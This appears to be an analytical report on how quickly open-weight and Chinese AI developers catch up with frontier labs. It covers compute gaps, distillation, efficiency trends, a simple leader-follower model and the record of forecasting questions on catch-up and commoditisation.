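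The frontier on the ECI has risen faster since reasoning models arrived. Developers have also spent much more, so returns on that spending may still be diminishing, but the leaders have not so far slowed enough for followers to catch up simply by continuing to improve.

To take first place, a follower has to improve by more than its gap to the leader. Kimi K3 scored 6.3 points more than K2.6, Moonshot AI's previous best model. It would have needed 11.5 points more to match Fable 5.

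## Why do followers catch up, and what could change the pace?

Moonshot AI and most other Chinese developers have far less compute than the leaders. They can still match earlier frontier models because the compute needed for a given level of capability falls quickly, and because they learn from the leaders' methods and models. A base rate from past catch-ups holds only while these causes persist.

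### Getting by on a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether companies with less compute can make up the difference by using it better. They can invent more efficient methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one, because doubling everyone's efficiency would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

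A follower could take the lead only by inventing new methods. DeepSeek has invented several widely admired ones, and a shortage of compute encourages a company to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. A failed experiment also wastes less compute in a small training run than in a huge one. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so the leaders, which have more of it, can test more ideas. The leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Google invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI built the first reasoning model.

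Many new methods also save more compute in larger training runs, according to experiments in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If the benefit grew by the same factor with every tenfold increase in size, a follower's run of 10²⁴ FLOP would become 3.1 times as efficient. The tenfold advantage of a leader with 10²⁵ FLOP would then grow to almost thirteenfold, even though both companies used the same method.

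Copying is cheaper than inventing, and a rival's success shows that the effort is worthwhile. But copies often perform worse than the original. RoseTTAFold, the academic near-reproduction of AlphaFold 2, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Followers that copy still have to do much of the research themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, for example, use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Ho therefore doubts that copying comes close to offsetting a tenfold gap.

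### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most promising way for followers to catch up because leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

DeepSeek's own work shows what distillation can do. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the output of R1, and Epoch AI compares their scores:

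| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

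The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% of its scores on AIME and GPQA. Ho finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) A follower that distils can therefore look much closer to the leader on some benchmarks than on others.

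Wider sets of tests suggest that distillation reduces the training needed by several times. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation alone probably saved less than sixfold. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably distilled from larger ones, are another example. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some other tests.

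Getting enough data is not the main obstacle. The models distilled from R1 needed about 4 billion tokens. If Anthropic's accusation is right, MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could have supplied some 100 billion tokens. But distillation can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so followers still need compute and practice tasks for it.

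Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the compute gap several-fold, and concludes that all three approaches together probably don't close it. For example, if distillation made a follower four times as efficient, a tenfold gap would still be 2.5-fold. This argument applies to competing at the frontier. Followers can still reach fixed targets, because the compute needed for those keeps falling.

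### How quickly does a fixed level get cheaper?

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used data on 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. A December 2025 analysis estimated a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

The two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text after pretraining. Their method leaves out performance on tasks such as coding and mathematics, as Ho acknowledged to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The method therefore misses most of the benefit of reasoning training.

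The later analysis used scores on Artificial Analysis' index. For each level of the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), it fitted a line through every model that reached the level with less training compute than any model before it. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average. These figures describe how quickly catching up comes to need less compute. Later developers know that the level is reachable, can copy published methods and can distil stronger models. A leader trying to reach a new level has none of these advantages, so its efficiency probably improves more slowly.

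The exact figures are uncertain. Results for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks, which would make them look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, and the analysis counted only training. Finally, the first model to reach a level may have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B accounted for most of the result. Excluding them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

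The author's final estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The ECI paper had used a similar method in an appendix and found a median of about tenfold, but described the method as unreliable.

A rough calculation connects these estimates with the record of catch-ups. If the compute needed for a fixed level falls r-fold a year, a tenth of the original amount is enough after

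12 / log₁₀(r) months

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in 25 months. A 16-fold yearly fall would shorten that to 10 months, and a 60-fold fall to 7 months. The observed median catch-up time of 7.1 months fits the faster estimates much better, but it supports them only loosely. Followers' own compute also grows, which shortens the wait, and the tenfold gap is between company budgets, which may differ from the gap between two particular training runs.

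### Why the gap can grow while the lag stays the same

Gan's model of a leader and a follower shows how the lag and the gap can move apart. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the leader gains 1 point a month and the follower is 6 points behind, a lag of six months. The follower keeps pace by gaining 0.2 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Then δ is 0.8/6, or about 13% a month.

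If the leader stops, diffusion fades and the follower slows from 1 point a month towards 0.2, so it takes ln(1 + 0.8/0.2)/δ, or 12 months, to catch up. In Gan's full version, where progress accelerates, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower also six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in only 4.4 months.

If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed v instead, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ. Changing one number at a time gives:

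| Change | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 points | 6.0 months |
| Leader twice as fast | 13.5 points | 6.8 months |
| Leader half as fast | 2.3 points | 4.5 months |
| Diffusion half as strong | 12.0 points | 12.0 months |

In the model, doubling the leader's speed more than doubles the gap but adds less than a month to the lag, because a follower learns faster when there is more to learn. Halving diffusion doubles both the gap and the lag. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much followers gain from diffusion. A leader that speeds up by using methods that need enormous compute might also be harder to copy, and the lag would then grow more than the table shows.

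Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before. The next table shows the effect of a constant seven-month lag at the paces of Epoch AI's two trend lines, 6 and 14 points a year, and at an imagined pace of 28. The last column gives the follower's score on the same imaginary benchmark as before (difficulty 150, slope 0.2), where a leader with an ECI of 155 scores 73%.

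| Frontier progress | Gap after seven months | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 3.5 points | 57% |
| 14 points a year | 8.2 points | 35% |
| 28 points a year | 16.3 points | 9% |

A headline saying that followers are "still seven months behind" could therefore describe a small or a very large difference in what the models can do.

### What could lengthen the lag?

American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. In April 2026 Ho thought the gap between the two countries' AI was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said it may be widening.

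The leaders may also have made catching up easier for a while by investing little in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, they focused on the later stages of training, where a modest amount of compute brought large gains. Epoch AI expected their training runs to grow again. Even so, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That upper limit is about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The size of a single run therefore measures only part of the leaders' advantage, which also includes the compute they use for experiments.

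If leaders reserve their best models for their own staff or a few chosen customers, followers can't distil them, and diffusion weakens. In Gan's model, weaker diffusion lengthens the lag far more than a faster leader does.

Leaders can also use their best models to speed up their own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's scores on its in-house capability index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but found no decisive evidence.

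Another possible explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress had already doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Which explanation is right matters for forecasts, because other followers could copy a training method, as Anthropic may have done, but would struggle to match a leader whose stronger models and larger computing budget keep speeding up its research.

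### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data suggesting that its progress in pretraining had become much faster. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of such probabilities over the whole text, so lower is better.

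OpenAI tested its models on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

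If this pace continues, followers will be chasing a faster leader than any in the catalogue of past catch-ups. But the jump may have been a single event. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a lot of unused compute at once. If so, the gap would widen once, and followers could then close it at their usual speed.

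On its own, the loss is also a poor guide to capability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the ECI frontier rose by more than 25 points. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which the loss does not reflect. Lorica (2026) similarly reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's test text was small and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

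According to Techkoll, METR found no break in the ECI that matches the break in the loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Both companies published figures only for their own models, so the data can't show whether followers' pretraining has also sped up. These figures are a reason to be less certain about the next catch-up, but they are weak evidence that the lag has already grown.

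### What could shorten the lag?

More compute would help followers most directly. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, and in the longer run they may be able to buy enough chips made in China. Meta, for example, is a follower with plenty of compute, and it released its first model at the frontier, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, according to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026). Three days later Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far.

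The lag of open-weight models can therefore shrink when a strong developer decides to publish its weights. Such decisions are hard to predict. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models, while Meta and Alibaba have at times moved towards them.

Followers would also benefit if the leaders' methods leaked, though some methods would probably help more than others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same were true at the frontier, knowing how a leader selects its data could help a follower more than knowing the design of the leader's model. Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less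 for large models.

Finally, the leaders could slow down voluntarily. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the company's loss figures partly to support shared safety standards, while admitting that they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered Anthropic's help with shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Companies could respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, as Lorica explains, or by using the waiting time to find better training methods, so the leaders might slow down less than the limit suggests.

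In Gan's model, a follower can't overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone, which is only 0.2 points a month in the example above. But a leader that slows down reduces its lead. At half speed, the lead eventually shrinks from 6 months to 4.5, and the time the leader could stop completely before the follower caught up falls from 12 months to about 7.

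## How did forecasting questions about catch-up resolve?

Every resolved question about matching an existing model came out Yes, except for one market that was cancelled. Of the questions about reaching the frontier, some resolved Yes and others No. But this record includes only a dozen forecasts, and a single model settled several of them.

Most of the questions come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and combines them into one forecast. On Manifold, people bet play money on questions written by other users, and the price of a Yes share serves as the forecast. The user who wrote a Manifold question normally decides how it resolves. Every October, the investor Nathan Benaich publishes ten predictions without probabilities in the State of AI Report, and he grades them a year later.

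This report has already discussed three of these questions: Metaculus' question on a downloadable model as good as GPT-4, the frontier question by RyanBeck and colleagues, and Manifold's cancelled market. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* gave developers until 2027 to match GPT-4 with an open-source model, and Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API* (2023) was about prices. *When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top* (NMorrison, 2023) asked for a date. Two other questions, both on Manifold, have clear outcomes: *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* and *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists a prediction about OpenAI's o1 among its past successes.

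| Event | Target | Opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as capable as the original GPT-4 widely available for download before 2025 (Metaculus) | fixed | 28 Sep 2023 | 64–73% on average | Yes |
| Open-source model with GPT-4's capabilities before 2027 (Metaculus) | fixed | – | 99% at close | Yes |
| Open-source model from Meta outperforms GPT-4 by the end of 2024 (Manifold) | fixed | – | – | Yes |
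| Open-source model beats GPT-4 in 2024 (Manifold) | fixed | – | 76% at one point | cancelled |
| Open-source model surpasses o1 (Benaich) | fixed | Oct 2024 | no probability | Yes |
| Frontier open-source model on 1 January 2024 (RyanBeck and colleagues) | moving | 10 Oct 2023 | 5.5% on average | No |
| The same on 1 January 2025 | moving | 10 Oct 2023 | 15% in Dec 2024 | Yes |
| The same on 1 January 2026 | moving | 10 Oct 2023 | 25% in Dec 2024 | annulled |
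| Date on which GPT-4 loses first place on Arena (NMorrison) | moving | 23 Sep 2023 | 19 Apr 2024 | 26 Mar 2024 |
| Open-source AI "unbeatable" at the end of 2025 (Manifold) | moving | – | 14% in 2024 | No |
| Chinese lab overtakes on a major leaderboard (State of AI Report) | moving | Oct 2025 | no probability | Yes (disputed) |
| OpenAI cuts the GPT-4 API price by two thirds before 2024 (Metaculus) | price | 8 Jun 2023 | 43% | Yes |

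Among the questions with fixed targets, four resolved Yes, none resolved No and one was cancelled. Among those with moving targets, two resolved Yes, two resolved No and one was annulled, not counting NMorrison's question, whose answer is a date.

### Four successes, two events

Metaculus resolved its download question on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1-405B. Manifold's question about Meta was resolved on the basis of the same model. Llama 3.1-405B was also the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4 on the ECI, so it probably settled the question that ran to 2027 as well. The four successes on fixed targets were therefore based on just two events, Llama 3.1-405B passing GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 passing o1 on some benchmarks. If followers succeeded only 70% of the time, two successes out of two would still happen about half the time.

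The sample also has selection bias. People write questions about famous models and events that sound likely. Long deadlines make a Yes more likely, and the question that ran to 2027 gave followers almost four years from GPT-4's release. None of these questions concerned a weaker developer such as Mistral AI. Cancellations also remove disputed cases, which are more likely to be close calls than clear successes.

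### Near the frontier or in front?

The Yes for 1 January 2025 must have required only that an open model be close to the leader, because none held first place. OpenAI's o1 led the ECI that day, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, was more than three months behind. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) also found that no open-weight model had ever been the sole leader on a broad index. The Yes is easier to defend if closeness was enough, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed model only 0.5% ahead of the best open-weight one in August 2024. That lead had grown to 3.3% by March 2026.

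The 15% forecast dates from about 27 December 2024, less than a week before the deadline, so there was hardly any AI progress left to predict. Forecasters either underrated DeepSeek-V3, which had come out the day before, or expected Metaculus to apply a stricter standard. Metaculus printed the 15% in a column headed "Me", but it was probably the crowd's forecast, because a separate group of 18 forecasters on Metaculus was about as sceptical. That group gave frontier open-source AI a 20% chance if no AI won a coding competition in 2024. No AI won one, and the question resolved Yes.

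In autumn 2025, apparently on 21 October, Metaculus annulled the part about 2026, so the state of AI on 1 January 2026 can't have been the reason. The most likely reason is a fault in the question itself. The forecast had risen from 25% in December 2024 to 64% earlier in October 2025, and because of the annulment, nobody learned whether this rise was justified.

Manifold's question about "unbeatable" open-source AI had a much higher bar. It was based on an October 2023 claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was the judge. It would resolve Yes only if open-source models were decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient at the end of 2025. They had to either fill the leaderboards while the successors of GPT-4 and Claude were far behind, or receive most of what businesses spent on running models. Doubtful cases would resolve No. One trader objected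 that Kimi K2 Thinking already matched the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost, but a lower cost was not enough unless open models also received most of the spending. The No resolution is therefore compatible with open models being strong.

The State of AI Report loosened its standard when it graded its prediction about China. *The State of AI 2025* (Air Street Press, 2025) predicted that a Chinese lab would top "a global leaderboard". *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* later made the test stricter: "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The State of AI Report nevertheless counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's WebDev board, which covers only web pages. Its grading note called this a lead on one task, not overall supremacy.

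By the stricter test the prediction failed, which would make the tally for questions with moving targets one Yes and three No. The choice of test also affects the State of AI Report's own record, which PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) gives as two hits, five partial successes and three misses. Benaich had a reputation for grading too harshly. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a LessWrong post about the previous year's grades, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says Benaich could have claimed seven or eight successes out of ten instead of five.

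### Why a closing forecast of 99% says nothing about skill

Metaculus' forecast for a downloadable GPT-4-level model closed at 99%, which gave it a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. But Llama 3.1-405B was already public by then, so forecasters could learn the answer from the news.

Suppose Anna gives the event an 80% chance from the start and Ben gives it 30%, and both move to 99% on the day Meta releases the model. Their closing scores are identical, but on the opening day Anna's forecast scored 0.04 and Ben's scored 0.49.

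Metaculus also calculates a baseline score, which covers the whole life of a question. If the event happens, a forecast of p earns

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

points, averaged over time. A constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and a constant 99% earns 98.6. The crowd's score on the downloadable model was only 35.3, according to Metaculus, as much as a constant forecast of 64% would have earned. The question resolved five months before its planned end. If those months count as zero in the average, the equivalent forecast is 73%. Either way, the crowd thought the event likely but was far from certain.

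The 5.5% for 1 January 2024 comes from the same calculation. The crowd earned 91.8 points on that part, the same score a constant forecast of 94.5% on No would have earned.

A closing forecast is more informative when the event comes as a surprise. The crowd still gave the GPT-4 price cut only a 43% chance when the question resolved. These are the Brier scores for forecasts made before the answer was obvious:

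| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier open-source model, 1 January 2024 | 5.5% | No | 0.003 |
| Open-source AI "unbeatable", end of 2025 | 14% | No | 0.020 |
| GPT-4 price cut | 43% | Yes | 0.325 |
| Frontier open-source AI (the conditional question) | 20% | Yes | 0.640 |
| Frontier open-source model, 1 January 2025 | 15% | Yes | 0.723 |

The 14% is a single trade on an earlier copy of the Manifold market, so it is only a rough guide to what traders believed. Without the conditional question, which concerns nearly the same event as the last row, the three moving targets average 0.248, hardly better than answering 50% every time. One large miss accounts for nearly all of that average, and the same forecasters would have scored very well with a different ruling on 1 January 2025.

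NMorrison's question was about a date, so it needs a different kind of score. The crowd's last median was 24 days later than the actual change of leader on Arena. On the ECI, GPT-4 lost the lead on 29 February 2024, 26 days before it lost first place on Arena, so the choice of ranking mattered about as much as the error in the forecast.

### When the wording decides the outcome

Manifold's question about Meta resolved Yes, but its creator had to waive one of the conditions, which was that Meta's model beat GPT-4's average score across the HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC benchmarks. Llama 3.1-405B scored 88.6% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4%, and 96.9% on ARC against 96.3%. Meta reported no HellaSwag score because the model might have seen the test questions in training. The creator chose Yes partly because Llama had a higher Arena rating. To beat GPT-4's average, Llama needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag,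 where GPT-4 scored 95.3%. It could plausibly have done so, but nobody had shown it. GPT-4 was also tested with worked examples in its prompts, and Llama without them.

Another question, Manifold's *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat*, named o1 in its title, but its author changed the target to o1-preview, an earlier and weaker model, after people had bet. One trader who had bet on o1 called this a substantial change. By the ECI, DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-preview before the deadline but not o1, so the change reverses the answer on that measure.

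The market's actual rule was more lenient than a comparison on the ECI, since an open model only had to win on two major benchmarks. After a trader pointed out that Llama 3.1-405B already did so, the market's creator limited the choice to benchmarks on which o1-preview led. Under such a rule, R1 could beat the full o1. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME against o1's 79.2%, and 97.3% against 96.4% on a set of mathematics problems. Benaich also counted the prediction about o1 as a success based on margins like these, although R1 was three points behind on the ECI.

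Other questions had similar gaps. Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* used a win rate judged by AI models, and a trader asked "Which GPT-4?" because OpenAI had released several versions. In Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, a trader noted that a small model had already passed the threshold after training on leaked test questions. Its creator also counted stolen weights as open source, because the question was about misuse. Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT* combined quality with popularity, so the outcome could be unclear even if a rival had the better model.

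Such doubts affect prices even after the event. In July 2025, a year after the release of Llama 3.1-405B, Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* was still unresolved. Traders in a related market gave only an 82% chance that an open-source equivalent of GPT-4 would exist by the end of the year. Traders were more likely unsure how the market's author would rule, or no longer paying attention, than doubtful about AI progress.

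### Did forecasters expect too little?

We can use the ECI to answer several other Manifold questions independently, though a question's author may have resolved it differently. The prices for GPT-4 come from lists of related markets on the page for *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* and, for small models, from another copy of the same page. The price for o1 comes from *By the end of Q3 2025 will an open source model beat*.

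| Event | Price | Answer by the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Open model as good as GPT-4 by June 2024 | 12% | No (first match on 23 July) |
| Open model matches or beats GPT-4 by the end of 2024 | 83% | Yes (Llama 3.1-405B) |
| Open model with under 20 billion parameters beats GPT-4 by the end of 2024 | 13% | Yes (Phi-4) |
| Model as capable as GPT-4 runs on one 4090, a graphics card for gamers, by March 2025 | 31–35% | Yes (Phi-4) |
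| Open model beats o1-preview or o1 by the end of September 2025 | 76% | Yes |

Traders were right about when large open models would match GPT-4, but they underestimated small ones. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, scored well above GPT-4 on the ECI. It has 14 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up 14 gigabytes and fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. A question author could still have answered No, because a small model can do well on reasoning tests while knowing fewer facts than GPT-4.

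The answer for June 2024 is also debatable, since Qwen2-72B came within one point of GPT-4 early that month. Most of these prices were probably not early forecasts. Traders gave only a 2% chance that the first open model better than GPT-4 would come out in the first half of 2024, which suggests the price dates from when that half-year was nearly over or already past. The price for o1 came from a market with just three traders.

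A larger set of questions also suggests that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts about AI from Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all 69 questions, these errors cancelled out, leaving no sign of overall bias.

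The forecasts were only slightly better than chance. They averaged 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers scores 0, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across Metaculus. Forecasts for events about two years away were not clearly worse than those for events within a year. Leading forecasters and AI safety experts showed no bias on an earlier set of 34 questions, but that set was too small to examine benchmarks separately.

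Prieto's results are weak evidence about today's forecasters because most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The results also concern how fast the best models improve, not how fast followers catch up. If forecasters underestimate the progress of both leaders and followers, they will be too pessimistic about when followers reach a fixed target, but their forecasts of when followers reach a moving target could be wrong in either direction.

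### The trend line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the backward lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and Dborin extended a straight line through it that reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not take the date seriously, and repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks measured by Artificial Analysis. The average lag was nearly constant, at just under five months. On the coding index the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. The headline trend was therefore largely due to coding.

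The date also depended heavily on which releases were used. A line through yaroslavvb's lags for DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro on the same index reaches zero in mid-September 2026. Replacing V4-Pro with GLM-5.2, a later release, moves the date back by more than six months, to late March 2027.

A lag of zero also differs in kind from a lag of two months, because a follower can reach two months by matching a model that is already public, but to reach zero it has to match the leader's newest model. The line is based on how long followers took to match fixed targets, so extending it to zero uses that record to forecast how quickly they will match a moving one.

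Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. The calculation used Artificial Analysis' new Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on one scale. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. The lag was at its lowest, 64 days, when Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

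The flat average of just under five months was therefore more accurate than the line, missing by about two months instead of three. The comparison is loose because Dborin's 18 benchmarks and Raschka's index measure different things.

By then, Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed the Intelligence Index. On 27 October it replaced several of the tests, and 60% of the new version relies on private questions or hidden answers. Although the models hadn't changed, the gap between the best closed model and K3.1 Pro, which was available to use but not yet to download, went from 3 points on the old version to 12 on the new one. The best model whose weights were already public was 26 points behind. The gap on the old version was much closer to Dborin's forecast, and a bet that the gap would be under five points would have won on the old version and lost on the new one.

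### Questions still open

K3.1 Pro may also resolve a forecast from Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks. In April 2026, its forecasters estimated when an open-source model would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Their average was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. On Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro is already ahead of Fable 5, which is about as strong as Mythos Preview. Someone who cares mainly about hacking would want a separate test, because Kimi K3 was far worse at hacking than its general scores suggested.

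Sentinel's forecasters later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. Kimi K3 had scored 2.7 points below that. A fixed ECI threshold is easier to check than "Mythos-level", although Epoch AI's revisions could still move a model's score across it.

Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA* is due to resolve at the end of 2026. It resolves Yes if the best open-weight model is at most seven points behind on GPQA, and traders gave this a 52% chance in September 2024. One trader noticed that once an open-weight model scores 93%, no rival can be more than seven points ahead. The question would then resolve Yes because GPQA had become too easy, even if the leader were far stronger on harder tests.

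Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* has more careful rules for measuring the lag in 2027. They date a closed model from when a broad audience can use it and an open model from when anyone can download it. A match requires an equal average score on a diverse range of benchmarks. The rules start from the best open model and look back to the first closed model at its level, so the market measures a backward lag on release day rather than the catch-up time its title suggests. The market's expected answer is 9.3 months, three times the lag Raschka measured in December 2026, but only two people had traded.

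## Did the predictions that AI models would become a commodity come true?

The predictions came true for older levels of capability, but not for the newest models. Followers matched the leaders within months, and the price of a fixed level of capability fell steeply, much as forecasters had expected. But many buyers still pay a premium for the best models. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

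### What people predicted

The best-known prediction comes from an internal Google memo of April 2023. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, although they disagreed with it. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from rivals. He also argued that open-source models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed course, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were "comparable in quality".

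Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, posted a more specific forecast on 10 March 2024: seven to ten GPT-4-level models that year, price wars, very little moat for anyone and modest profits. He wrote in *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations* that same month that many companies seemed to be catching up with OpenAI.

Two hosts of the investment podcast All-In made looser predictions, both recorded by All-In Predictions (2025), a website that grades the podcast's forecasts. Around May 2024, Chamath Palihapitiya said that "the models will roughly all be the same" and that customers would pay for the software around them. In early 2025, Jason Calacanis said that language models were "not worth anything" and would all become open source and commoditised.

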